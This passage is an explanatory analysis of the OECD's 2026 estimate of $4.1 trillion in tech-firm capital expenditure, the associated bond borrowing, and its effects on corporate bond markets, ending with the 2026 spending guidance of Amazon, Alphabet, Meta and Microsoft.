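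Alphabet's commitments are far larger. At the end of September 2026 it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The purchase commitments alone are 2.3 times its 2025 revenue. They run over several years and cover data-centre equipment, energy, and goods that Alphabet will resell, since it now sells systems built around its own AI chips.

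The Moody's total for the five firms includes Oracle and Microsoft but is not broken down by company. Microsoft depends on other companies' buildings, and in October it cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". The cut suggests Microsoft counts some leased data centres as capital expenditure when it takes them over. Accountants treat a lease that is close to a purchase, known as a finance lease, much as if the company had bought the building with borrowed money. Meta's Louisiana leases are operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting.

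Most of these sums are not debt, or not yet:

| Promise | Amount | Is it debt? |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet's bonds | $27 billion | Yes, but Beignet owes it, not Meta |
| Five firms' leases already begun, end of 2025 | $307 billion | Moody's counts them as debt, at a discounted value |
| Five firms' leases not yet begun, end of 2025 | $662 billion | Not until the leases begin |
| Meta's Louisiana guarantee | Up to $28 billion | Only if Meta leaves and the campus has lost enough value |
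| Alphabet's purchase commitments, September 2026 | $924 billion | No, these are promises to buy |
| Alphabet's leases not yet begun and other obligations, September 2026 | $152 billion | The leases become liabilities when they begin |

The amounts can't be added together. Part of Alphabet's $152 billion may already be in the $662 billion, and Meta's guarantee covers much of the same risk as Beignet's bonds.

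They also can't simply be added to the OECD's $4.1 trillion. When Alphabet takes delivery of chips for its own data centres, their cost becomes capital expenditure, which analysts have presumably included in their forecasts. But companies report rent on an operating lease as a running cost. The $12.3 billion that Meta will pay for its first four years in Louisiana will never appear in its capital expenditure, even though it pays for a data centre that Meta would otherwise have had to build.

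## March 2026: how the OECD reached $4.1 trillion and its borrowing estimates

The OECD reached $4.1 trillion by adding up consensus estimates of each firm's capital expenditure for each year from 2026 to 2030, using data from the financial data companies FactSet and LSEG. The main complication was that Alibaba, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle don't end their financial years in December.

Apple's 2026 financial year, for example, runs from October 2025 to September 2026, so nine of its months fall in calendar 2026. The last three months of calendar 2026 belong to Apple's 2027 financial year. The OECD therefore adds 9/12 of the estimate for financial 2026 to 3/12 of the estimate for financial 2027. If analysts expected a firm with Apple's calendar to spend $12 billion in the first year and $16 billion in the second, its calendar 2026 figure would be $9 billion plus $4 billion, or $13 billion.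 Oracle's year ends in May, so its weights are 5/12 and 7/12.

This method assumes that firms spend evenly through each financial year, which is wrong for firms whose spending rises every quarter. It underestimates Apple's spending in the first nine months of the calendar year and overestimates it in the last three. These errors partly cancel out and have little effect over five years.

The OECD had no 2030 estimates for Alibaba, Apple and Tencent, so it assumed that each would spend the same in 2030 as in 2029. This assumption also has little effect on the total. The four largest spenders account for $3.5 trillion, which leaves $0.6 trillion for the other five firms, or about $120 billion a year. Even if all five increased their spending by 10% in 2030, they would add only about $12 billion, or 0.3% of the total. The gaps are more worrying because they suggest that few analysts forecast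 that far ahead, so the 2030 consensus for the other firms may average only a handful of estimates.

The OECD doesn't name the four largest spenders, but they are almost certainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reported in February that these four planned to spend around $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025. Oracle is the only other plausible candidate, but its share must be far smaller than any of theirs, because Patience (2026), in *AI Capex 2026*, put all five firms' combined spending at $660 billion to $690 billion.

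The $4.1 trillion is therefore mostly a forecast about four companies, and it was a cautious one. If they spent $650 billion in 2026, they would need to average only about $710 billion a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach $3.5 trillion. Their spending would have to almost level off after growing by about 80% in 2026.

### The comparison with American companies

The nine firms' annual spending is about 27% of what American non-financial companies invest in a year, but the two amounts are measured slightly differently. The Federal Reserve, whose accounts the OECD uses, counts research and software development as investment, while technology companies mostly treat their engineers' wages as a running cost. It is fairer to compare reported capital expenditure on both sides. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 30% of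 capital expenditure by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, in 2025, up from 13% in 2020.

### Three borrowing scenarios

The OECD estimates the nine firms' bond sales by multiplying their capital expenditure by the share that bonds might pay for. Its base case is 29%, the average ratio of the firms' bond sales to their capital expenditure from 2020 to 2025. It also calculates a high case of 50%, and its chart includes a low case of 20% that the OECD doesn't discuss in the text. It then compares the results with average annual bond sales by non-financial companies worldwide from 2020 to 2025.

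| Share of capital expenditure paid for with bonds | Bonds sold, 2026–2030 | Average per year | Share of average yearly sales, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.82 trillion | $164 billion | about 6% |
| 29% | $1.19 trillion | $238 billion | 9% |
| 50% | $2.05 trillion | $410 billion | 15% |

The $1.2 trillion that the OECD lists among its key figures comes from the base case. Even in the low case, the nine firms would sell a third more bonds each year than they did in 2025, their record year.

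The OECD doesn't state the size of the yearly market behind these percentages, but its figures imply it. If $238 billion is 9% of the market, the market is about $2.6 trillion a year. If $410 billion is 15%, it is about $2.7 trillion, and rounding explains the difference. The 2025 figures give a similar size, about $2.8 trillion, because the nine firms' $122 billion was 45% of technology companies' bond sales, which were 9.6% of all bond sales by non-financial companies.

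The OECD describes the 15% as the yearly average for 2026 to 2030 in the chapter's key findings, but as the value for 2030 alone in the main text. The average must be right, because the 50% case is the 29% case multiplied by 50/29. If the 29% case averages 9%, the 50% case must average about 15%. If spending rises over the period, the share in 2030 would be higher. For example, with capital expenditure of $950 billion that year, the nine firms would sell $475 billion of bonds in the 50% case, or nearly 18% of the past average.

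The percentages also depend on the comparison years. As the OECD points out, 2020 and 2021 were record years for corporate borrowing, and including them makes the nine firms' share look smaller. Inflation makes the share look larger, because the OECD converts past bond sales into 2025 dollars, while analysts forecast spending in the dollars of each future year. With inflation of 2.5% a year, $410 billion in 2030 would be worth about $360 billion in 2025 dollars, which would lower the share from 15% to 13%.

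### Why 29% is a shaky guide

The OECD calculates the 29% by dividing all of the firms' bond sales by all of their capital expenditure, whatever the bonds paid for. Many of the bonds paid for share buybacks or replaced older bonds, so the 29% isn't the share of past investment that the firms paid for with bonds. If a firm paid for all its investment with its own cash and sold bonds only to buy back shares, its ratio would still be positive, and the OECD would predict that it will borrow more whenever it invests more.

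The hypothetical firm from earlier, which earns 100 a year from operations, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it has been investing 40 a year and selling 12 of bonds, or 30% of its investment, to buy back shares. If it raises its investment to 90, it would sell 27 of bonds at that ratio, although its cash flow still covers the investment. If it raises its investment to 160, it would sell 48, but it is now 60 short even if it stops the buybacks. A firm's need to borrow depends on how far its investment exceeds its cash flow, so a fixed percentage of investment overestimates borrowing when that gap is small and underestimates it when the gap is large.

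The 29% also seems high for the firms that do most of the building. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending totaling about $1.2 trillion from 2020 to 2025. Vanguard doesn't name the firms, but its 2020 figure of $97 billion matches Van Nieuwerburgh's for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. Bank of America's estimates of those five firms' debt sales, excluding the Louisiana project, total about $234 billion over the same six years. That is 20% of their capital expenditure, the same as the OECD's low case. The nine-firm ratio is probably higher because it includes companies such as Apple, which has borrowed heavily but has comparatively little capital expenditure.

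The OECD nonetheless calls its base case conservative, because it thinks the planned investment is more than the firms can reasonably pay for with their own cash and new shares. This was less certain in March than the OECD suggests. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, the consensus forecast was that the big American firms would spend $667 billion in 2026, about 92% of their operating cash flow, which implies a cash flow of about $725 billion. In the OECD's estimate, the four largest spenders would invest an average of $700 billion a year until 2030. Together they could just about pay for that from their operating cash flow, even if it never grew.

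The firms would have almost nothing left for dividends, buybacks and debt repayment, though, and one firm can't use another's spare cash. Van Nieuwerburgh's projections for 2026 were worse, with the five big American firms investing more than they earn from operations. The OECD was right to expect a lot of borrowing, but its spending forecast doesn't imply that the firms must issue at least $1.2 trillion of bonds.

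Separate companies such as Beignet make the ratio even harder to interpret because, as the BIS notes, they lower both the firm's capital expenditure and its own borrowing. If the nine firms moved $400 billion of the $4.1 trillion into separate companies that borrowed 80% of the cost, the OECD's method would predict about $120 billion less in bonds, because the firms' own capital expenditure would be lower. But the separate companies would borrow $320 billion, so total borrowing would rise by about $200 billion.

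### How accurate analysts have been

Analysts badly underestimated AI spending in 2024 and 2025, the two years before the OECD used their forecasts. At the start of each year, they expected the largest firms' capital expenditure to grow by about 20%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). It grew by more than 50% in both years.

*AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) gives the amounts in dollars. Kindig runs a firm that sells research on AI shares and owns some of them, so she has an interest in high spending, but her figures show the same pattern as Goldman's. Analysts first expected about $200 billion for 2024, and the firms spent just over $250 billion. In September 2024 analysts expected $253 billion for 2025, and early in 2025 they expected $280 billion. The firms spent $410 billion, 46% more than the later estimate.

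The forecasts for single companies were just as far off. Before Alphabet announced its 2025 plans, analysts expected it to spend $58.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion and then spent $91.4 billion. Analysts expected Meta to spend $50.7 billion. Meta said it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion and then spent $72.2 billion. Both companies underestimated their own spending with less than a year to go.

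Analysts were underestimating technology firms' spending even before the AI boom. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) examined more than a decade of forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and found that analysts had raised their first estimates by an average of 33%. One likely reason is that companies usually announce spending plans only for the year ahead. Analysts have to guess at later years, and they tend to assume that a surge will soon slow. In December 2025, they expected the largest firms' yearly spending growth to fall from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026.

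The OECD doesn't say when it collected its estimates, and the date matters because spending forecasts rose quickly in early 2026. On 26 January 2026, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put the consensus for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft at almost $500 billion for 2026. Less than two weeks later, the same firms without Apple were planning to spend about $650 billion. Goldman's count of the consensus rose by $127 billion during that round of company results. If the OECD collected its estimates before then, its total was already out of date when it published the report in March. Adding $127 billion to each of the five years would raise the total by $635 billion, to more than $4.7 trillion.

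The record suggests that $4.1 trillion was more likely to be too low than too high, and by August analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle alone to spend $5.3 trillion by 2030. But the checks for 2024 and 2025 cover forecasts made no more than about 16 months ahead, during a boom, so they are weak evidence for 2029 or 2030. Spending can also fall, as it did in 2023, from $159 billion to $154 billion in Vanguard's figures.

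An error in the spending forecast could cause a much larger error in the borrowing forecast. If the nine firms spent $1 trillion more than expected, the OECD's base case would add $290 billion of bonds. But most of the extra $1 trillion would have to come from savings or outside investors, unless the extra data centres quickly earned money or the firms cut their dividends and buybacks.

### Who is missing from the total

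The nine firms don't include the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, or SpaceX, which builds its own AI data centres. The group also excludes specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, and companies that build power stations and power lines for data centres.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment worldwide will total around $1 trillion in 2026. That is more than the average of $820 billion a year that the OECD expects the nine firms to invest, even though the OECD's figure also includes their non-AI spending.

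The $4.1 trillion already includes some of the missing companies' AI spending, so adding all of it would count some money twice. The economist Jessica Wachter pointed out to Barron's that OpenAI and Anthropic are customers of the big cloud firms. When OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle buys the chips, and their cost is in Oracle's capital expenditure. Only what OpenAI builds for itself is missing from the total. But if Microsoft rents chips from a specialist cloud company, that company bought the chips, and their cost may never appear in Microsoft's capital expenditure. Power companies also pay for their own power stations and recover the money through electricity bills, which are a running cost for the nine firms.

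### Why McKinsey's $5.2 trillion can't be added

Alongside its own estimate, the OECD cites a 2025 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that the world needs to invest $5.2 trillion in AI data centres by 2030. The OECD stresses that McKinsey's figure leaves out cloud providers such as the nine firms, and writes that bond sales by property, energy and hardware companies will come "in addition to" theirs. A reader could easily conclude that the two totals add up to $9.3 trillion.

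McKinsey's *The cost of compute* starts from the demand for computing. It assumes that the world will add 125 gigawatts of AI data centres between 2025 and 2030, and estimates what they would cost. If only 78 gigawatts are needed, the cost falls to $3.7 trillion, and if 205 are needed, it rises to $7.9 trillion. McKinsey divides the $5.2 trillion among three groups of companies:

- $0.8 trillion for "builders", which buy land and put up the buildings;
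- $1.3 trillion for "energizers", which supply power, cooling and electrical equipment;
- $3.1 trillion for "technology developers and designers", which make the chips and servers.

McKinsey leaves out "operators", a group that includes the big cloud firms, because their spending on things like data-centre software and automation is hard to separate from their research budgets. It does include the chips they buy.

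The OECD reads the $3.1 trillion as money that chipmakers and hardware suppliers will invest themselves, but it is money their customers will pay them, so they don't have to raise it. The nine firms are among the biggest of those customers. The OECD's reading is consistent with McKinsey's wording, which calls the sum these companies' "capital expenditure" and refers to their "investment needs". But the items McKinsey lists are graphics chips, memory, servers and racks, which these companies make to sell. *The data center dividend*, a later McKinsey breakdown that also covers ordinary data centres, puts servers at about $3.5 trillion and storage at about $0.8 trillion.

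The cost per megawatt supports this reading. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) reproduces a McKinsey chart that splits the same $5.2 trillion into $1.6 trillion for data-centre infrastructure, $3.3 trillion for computing equipment and $0.3 trillion for power. Spread over 125 gigawatts, the infrastructure costs about $13 million per megawatt, close to Morgan Stanley's $12 million for the land, building, cooling and cabling of an AI data centre. The equipment costs about $26 million per megawatt, compared with Morgan Stanley's $17 million, but McKinsey's figure should be higher because it includes replacing the AI chips every four years. If the $3.1 trillion were for chip factories rather than for equipping data centres, there would be no reason for the figures to be so similar.

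Adding the two totals would therefore count many of the same chips twice. If Microsoft buys $1 billion of chips for an AI data centre, the OECD counts that money as capital expenditure and McKinsey counts it as equipment cost. The estimates overlap only partly, because McKinsey's also includes data centres that other companies will own, new power supply and spending in 2025, while the OECD's also includes Amazon's warehouses, Apple's shops and data centres for ordinary cloud computing. Neither gives enough detail to work out the exact overlap, but the total without double counting must be well below $9.3 trillion.

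Counting chips when they are sold avoids the problem, because each chip is counted once, whoever buys it. Goldman Sachs did this in another forecast. It started from projections for the chipmaker Nvidia, assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing, and added the cost of the buildings and power that the chips need. The total is about $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031. Subtracting the $1.64 trillion that Goldman expects in 2031 leaves about $6 trillion for the five years that the OECD covers. That is $1.9 trillion more than the OECD's total, but the gap doesn't just reflect spending by companies the OECD left out, because Goldman may also expect faster growth and doesn't count the nine firms' spending on things other than AI.

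## March 2026: what the OECD expected the borrowing to do to bond markets

The OECD thinks the corporate bond market may become more like the stock market if the nine firms sell about $1.2 trillion of bonds by 2030. A handful of companies would owe more of the debt, lenders would carry more of the risk that shareholders normally carry, and bond and share prices would move together more closely. The OECD raises this as a question for policymakers to study, not as a firm prediction.

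Bondholders and shareholders in the same company have very different prospects. Suppose a company builds a data centre for 100, of which it borrows 80. If the data centre turns out to be worth 200, the shareholders' 20 becomes 120, while the lenders still get only 80 plus interest. If it turns out to be worth 40 and the company owns nothing else, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose half their money.

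### A few large borrowers

At the end of 2025, the nine firms made up 12% of the value of the world's stock markets, more than the entire Chinese market. Stock markets can become this concentrated because a successful company's share price can multiply, but the price of its bonds can't rise far above what it has promised to repay. A company's share of the bond market therefore grows mostly when it borrows more. For the past 25 years, the 100 largest borrowers have owed about a third of all corporate debt.

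The OECD thinks the nine firms could change that, because they have so little debt for their size. On its own figures, the change would be modest. The top 100 companies owe about a third of the $36.4 trillion of corporate bonds, or $12.1 trillion. If the nine firms added $1.2 trillion to this and no other company's debt changed, the top 100 would owe about 35% of the total. If the nine firms sold $2.05 trillion of bonds, as in the OECD's high case, the share would be 37%. Both figures overstate the share by ignoring the old bonds that the nine firms will repay, but understate it by ignoring the debts of separate companies such as Beignet.

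The effect would be larger among highly rated American companies. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculated in January that Amazon would become one of the three largest issuers in the investment-grade indices if the big technology firms paid for just 20% of their AI spending with such bonds (Quartz, 2026). The OECD's low case uses the same 20% share. According to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, the five largest American firms could exceed 5% of the investment-grade index by the end of 2026.

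Estimates of the AI industry's share of the corporate bond market depend on which companies they include. Technology companies make up about 10% of Bloomberg's index of American corporate bonds, according to Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026). JPMorgan put "AI and data-centre-related issuers" at 14.5% of its own index and expected them to pass 20% by 2030, as reported in City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026). JPMorgan's group presumably includes power companies and other suppliers.

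The OECD also measures how concentrated each industry's debt is, by squaring each company's share of the debt and adding up the results. An industry with ten equal borrowers scores 0.1. If one borrower owes half and five others owe 10% each, the score is 0.3. Technology has the second-highest score, after telecoms, but it owes ten times as much in bonds as telecoms. As technology grows, the market is therefore shifting from many similar-sized borrowers to a few very large ones.

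### How an index fund ends up lending to the biggest borrowers

A bond index is a list of bonds that investors use to measure the market. Each company's weight depends on the market value of its bonds, so the companies with the most bond debt have the largest weights. An index fund, also called a passive fund, holds bonds to match the index.

If a bond index is worth 1,000 and one company owes 20 of that, or 2%, an index fund with 100 to invest holds 2 of that company's bonds. Suppose the company then sells another 80. It now owes 100 out of 1,080, or 9.3%, so the fund has to buy 7.3 more of its bonds and sell 7.3 of everyone else's, even if the company has become riskier. In a share index, a company usually gains weight because its share price has risen, and the fund doesn't have to buy anything, since the shares it already owns have risen too.

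Mark Versey, chief executive of the fund manager Aviva Investors, worries that this creates a loop. In *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market* (Versey, 2026), he argues that more borrowing raises a company's index weight, so index funds must buy more of its bonds, which keeps its interest costs low and lets it borrow still more. He thinks the same happened in the last decade to American shale oil and gas producers, whose spreads stayed narrow for too long before lenders suffered heavy losses.

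The loop is real but weaker than it sounds, because if index funds own a fifth of the market, as in the example, they will buy a little under a fifth of the new bonds. Other investors have to buy the rest, and they can refuse or ask for more interest. Versey gives no figures to show that index funds, rather than general optimism about shale, kept those spreads narrow. Versey also accepts that the comparison has limits, since the technology firms pay for much of their investment from their own cash and "will survive" even if it fails.

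Versey proposes limiting how much of an index any one company can make up, or letting fund managers choose their bonds, a service Aviva Investors sells. A limit would reduce the damage from a single default. If a company makes up 3% of an index and its bondholders recover only 40% of their money, an index fund loses 1.8%, more than two years of extra interest at a spread of 80 basis points. But a limit on Alphabet or Microsoft would push money towards companies with lower credit ratings.

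For now, the OECD considers the risk of such a default minor, because the firms are mostly very profitable and highly rated. Even after their recent borrowing, most of the big technology firms would have leverage (probably the ratio of debt to yearly earnings) of 0.4 to 0.7, compared with just under 3 for the average American investment-grade company, according to M&G Investments figures in Quartz (2026).

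More technology debt can spread an investor's risk, since banks still make up about 21% of Bloomberg's American index, twice technology's share. In Europe, economists at the European Central Bank found that five American firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made up only slightly over 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices in August. Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Big tech, big debt* that technology's weight in European indices is about a third of its weight in American ones, and that these firms often have better ratings than European borrowers. But they expect index funds to add to the pressure on other companies' bonds as the five firms' weight grows.

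Another concern is whether investors can buy so many new bonds. They bought the nine firms' $122 billion in 2025 without wider strain. Payden & Rygel's *IG issuance as a share of US nonfinancial corporate debt* (2026) puts the investment-grade bonds expected in 2026, a record $1.8 trillion, at only 12% of the debt that American companies already owe. The fund manager argues that bond sales naturally grow with the economy. This is a good answer to fears about the total amount, but it doesn't address how much of the total a few firms owe.

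### Lending against uncertain profits

The OECD's second concern is that companies are promising lenders fixed payments based on AI profits they may never earn. In the example of the data centre costing 100, lenders share the shareholders' losses in the bad case but not their gains in the good one. The OECD therefore describes some AI debt as having "equity-like" risk.

This fits a company that owns a single data centre much better than it fits the nine firms, which repay their bonds from the earnings of the whole business. That protection shrinks as a firm borrows more, but at the start of 2026 most of the nine could have borrowed much more before losing it.

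Some lenders rely on the data centre itself as security. In data centres built for cloud computing, most of the cost was in the land, building, wiring and cooling, so lenders could treat them much like offices or warehouses. If the borrower stopped paying, they could take the property and find another tenant. In an AI data centre, the computing equipment costs three to four times as much as the building, according to Goldman Sachs' *Powering the AI Era* (2025), the OECD's source. That equipment is poor security for a long loan because better chips may soon replace it.

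Two other estimates of this ratio are lower. Morgan Stanley's costs per megawatt imply that chips and servers cost 1.4 times as much as everything else, and McKinsey's breakdown of its $5.2 trillion implies about 1.5 times, even with replacement chips included. Goldman's ratio seems to come from a more expensive kind of data centre. Goldman puts the cost of a typical 250-megawatt AI data centre at $12 billion, or $48 million per megawatt, compared with Morgan Stanley's $29 million. The equipment costs more than the building in all three estimates, but how much more is uncertain.

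Many lenders don't lend against the chips. Meta's Louisiana project has $29 billion of funding for about 2 gigawatts, or $14.5 million per megawatt. That is close to Morgan Stanley's figure of $12 million per megawatt for an AI data centre without its chips and servers, so Beignet's bondholders are apparently paying for a building that Meta will fill with its own equipment.

The building could still lose much of its value if Meta left. Goldman warns that remote data centres may become less useful if demand shifts from training AI models to running them for customers, who want quick answers, because distance causes delay. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) chapter *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) adds that many data centres depend on the same few big tenants. If those tenants all cut back at once, an owner would struggle to replace one with another.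 A site with power would probably keep some value, though, because the IMF says new grid connections now take two to seven years. When Goldman wrote, only 3% of data-centre space was empty.

Lenders therefore look mainly at the lease. A developer typically borrows from banks and private credit funds during construction, when the building earns nothing. Once a tenant is paying rent, the developer repays those loans by selling bonds backed by the building and its rent. Goldman says this refinancing cuts the interest rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Investors also value a leased building more highly, so the owner can borrow more against it and put the extra cash into the next data centre. The market for these bonds is still small, with $46 billion of sales since 2018, according to the IMF.

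The OECD concludes that lenders now depend less on the property and more on the tenant's payments, and says this makes their position more like owning shares. The first claim is convincing, but whether the comparison with shares holds depends on the tenant. A holder of an ordinary Meta bond also relies on Meta's payments rather than on a building, and that doesn't make the bond like a share. But when the tenant is a young AI company that can pay its rent only if its products succeed, the lender faces something close to a shareholder's risk. Goldman notes that such companies, unlike the big technology firms, have "startup financial profiles".

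How quickly chips become outdated could affect the big firms' bonds too. The IMF estimates that if the firms' buildings and equipment lasted an average of three years rather than seven, and the firms borrowed to replace them, insuring their debt would cost about 60 basis points more. The IMF still sees this mainly as a business risk for the firms rather than an immediate threat to the financial system.

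### Why the price of default insurance says little

Credit default swap (CDS) prices for some of the nine firms had risen by March 2026. An investor who buys a CDS on Oracle bonds pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if Oracle defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year. The fee should rise when a default becomes more likely, so people often treat CDS prices as a measure of how worried investors are.

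CDS prices can rise even if the firms haven't become riskier. The OECD points out that investors may have wanted more insurance because they had lent more to the same few companies. A bank that has already lent Oracle as much as its rules allow might buy a CDS so that it can lend more, even if its opinion of Oracle hasn't changed.

It also takes little trading to move the price. CDS trading reached a record $41.8 trillion in 2025, but *CDS Market Dynamics*, from the industry's trade association, ISDA, shows that 93.3% of it was in contracts that cover a whole list of borrowers. That left about $2.8 trillion for contracts on individual companies and governments. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, found in *Credit default swaps* (2025) that few trades in these contracts set prices, and that a small number of traders account for many of them.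 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, also found that limited trading can move prices, according to FindKnowDo's *IOSCO Evaluates Transparency and Liquidity in the Single-Name CDS Market*.

The BIS found that CDS prices rose most for firms with lower credit ratings, which suggests that worries about repayment contributed to the rise. The BIS attributes the rise to the number of new bonds and to doubts about whether the projects will be profitable.

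### Bonds and shares moving together

The OECD calculates a hedge ratio to see whether bonds have started to behave more like shares. The ratio measures how much credit spreads change when share prices change by 1%. It gets its name from investors who use it to decide how much of one asset to hold to offset losses on another. If the ratio is minus 3 basis points, spreads widen by about 30 basis points when share prices fall by 10%. A bond that loses 6% of its value for each percentage point of extra yield would then fall by 1.8%.

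The OECD uses monthly data for a global index of investment-grade corporate bonds and the MSCI World share index. The ratio became strongly negative in 2008 and 2020, when frightened investors sold both shares and corporate bonds and bought government debt. It has also fallen gradually over a much longer period, so the same fall in share prices now comes with a larger rise in spreads.

Corporate bond and share prices have also been more closely correlated since 2022 than in the 2010s, both for bonds and shares issued by the same companies and for the two global indices. The increase was more than twice as large for the indices, although their correlation started lower.

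The OECD suggests two possible causes. Investment funds and electronic traders have become more important in the bond market, and they may trade bonds and shares in similar ways. Or the same companies may make up more of both indices, so that someone who buys both is increasingly investing in the same businesses. The second explanation would help account for the larger increase in the indices, because a company's own bonds and shares already depended on the same business.

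The OECD warns that its data can't show which explanation is right, if either is, and that the difference between the two increases may not be statistically reliable. A simpler possible explanation is that government bonds and shares, which mostly moved in opposite directions after 2000, have tended to move together since 2022, as they did for most of the 20th century. When interest rates rise, corporate bond prices fall along with government bond prices, even if no company has become riskier, so this change alone would have raised the correlation between corporate bonds and shares. The hedge ratio is better evidence of a change in corporate debt because it uses spreads, which remove most of the effect of government interest rates.

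The nine firms' borrowing can hardly have caused the increase in the correlation between bonds and shares so far. Vanguard shows that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold only about 2% of new American investment-grade bonds in 2023 and 2024, a smaller proportion than in 2020 and 2021. Their large sales began in autumn 2025, when the correlation had already risen. More borrowing by the nine could strengthen the correlation, because they already dominate share indices. Investors who hold bonds to soften losses on shares would then get less protection if AI companies did worse than expected.

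### Why low spreads don't mainly mean safer companies

The nine firms began their large bond sales at a time when companies could borrow at unusually narrow spreads. To find out why, the OECD studied 6,600 dollar bonds from a fund that tracks a global investment-grade index. For each bond and month, it calculated the spread over a US government bond with the same schedule of payments. It then used a statistical model to split the spread into four parts:

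spread = features of the bond + default risk + liquidity + remainder

The features include the bond's age, interest rate and time to repayment. To measure default risk, the OECD estimates how far the value of a company's assets would have to fall before they no longer covered its debts. If the assets are worth 100, the debts are 40 and the assets' value typically moves by 20 in a year, the value would have to fall by three times its usual yearly movement. Nobody can observe the market value of all a company's assets, so the OECD infers it from the company's debts, its share price and how much that price swings.

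Liquidity is how little it costs an investor to sell the bond. The OECD measures it by the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. The remainder is what the other three parts can't explain, and the OECD interprets it as investors' appetite for risk. When investors are keen to lend, they accept less interest than a company's risk would normally require, and the remainder is negative.

Spreads fell by 97 basis points between 2013 and 2025. Better liquidity accounts for 34 of these. Compensation for default risk rose slightly, so safer companies can't explain the fall. Most of the other 63 basis points presumably reflect investors' greater willingness to take risks. The part of the spread that neither default risk nor liquidity explains has been negative since 2023 and recently reached its lowest level on record.

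Bonds have become much easier to trade. The average gap between buying and selling prices fell from 77 basis points of a bond's face value in 2013 to 33 in 2025. By November 2025, about half of American corporate bond trading was electronic. Investors can also trade a basket of bonds at once, which makes it easier to sell the ones that few people want. But this liquidity may disappear when investors most need it. When investors rushed to sell in March 2020, dealers also sold bonds instead of buying them, and central banks had to step in.

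The split is less precise than it looks. Dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they become nervous about defaults, so the model may attribute some default risk to liquidity. The OECD also warns against reading the 34 basis points as proof of causation. The model's remainders average roughly zero over the whole period, so a negative figure means investors charged less than they usually had since 2013, not that they lent at a loss.

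The remainder also includes anything else the OECD didn't measure. If investors now see US government debt as riskier, for example, the spread between corporate and government bonds would shrink even if they were no more willing to take risks with companies. The OECD names rising government yields as one reason for narrow spreads, but its model has no separate component for them. The model uses share prices to estimate default risk, so it would underestimate that risk if the AI boom has made shares too expensive.

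The typical company in the index earned 6.9 times its interest bill in 2024, compared with a historical average of 5.9, and forecasters expected fewer defaults. The OECD accepts that these figures are good but concludes that they are not the main reason spreads fell. Companies that had already sold bonds would keep their low fixed rates. The nine firms had yet to sell most of the $1.2 trillion of bonds, and if investors became more cautious, they would have to pay higher interest on those bonds even if the firms were as safe as before.

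## Spring to autumn 2026: spending plans outgrow the forecast

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned a little over $640 billion of capital expenditure for the year. By October they planned between $720 billion and $740 billion. The OECD forecasts that the four largest spenders will invest $3.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $700 billion a year, so they are on course to exceed that average in the first year.

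The table shows the four firms' guidance, meaning the spending plans that they announce to investors, as compiled by Fitzgerald.

| Date of plan | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | over $640 billion |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
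| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

The figures match Amazon's February announcement and Meta's announcements in January and July (Meta, 2026). Microsoft's first figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate, so the rise since the start of the year is approximate.

Alphabet's plan, announced on 4 February, far exceeded the roughly $119.5 billion that analysts had expected just beforehand, according to Bloomberg data in Advisor Perspectives (2026). By July, the consensus had risen to $187.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026), only slightly below the plan, but Alphabet raised the plan again shortly afterwards. If the OECD collected its estimates before February, it underestimated Alphabet's 2026 spending by about $80 billion.

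Microsoft had expected to spend $190 billion in 2026, more than the table shows, but in July it lowered the figure to $175 billion because of an accounting change, according to *微软电话会* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Microsoft had revised how long it expects its data centres and offices to last, which probably affected how it classifies some leases. A lease can count as a finance lease if it covers most of a building's life, and a longer expected life makes that less likely. Some leases would then become ordinary rent and drop out of capital expenditure, although Microsoft was planning to use just as many buildings. Without the change, the October total would be about $735 billion to $755 billion.

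### Third-quarter spending and plans for 2027

The four firms spent $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald gives the figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) gives Microsoft's. The last column shows how much more each firm must spend to meet its plan for the year.

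| Firm | Spending, July–September | Growth in a year | Left for October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | roughly $45–50 billion |
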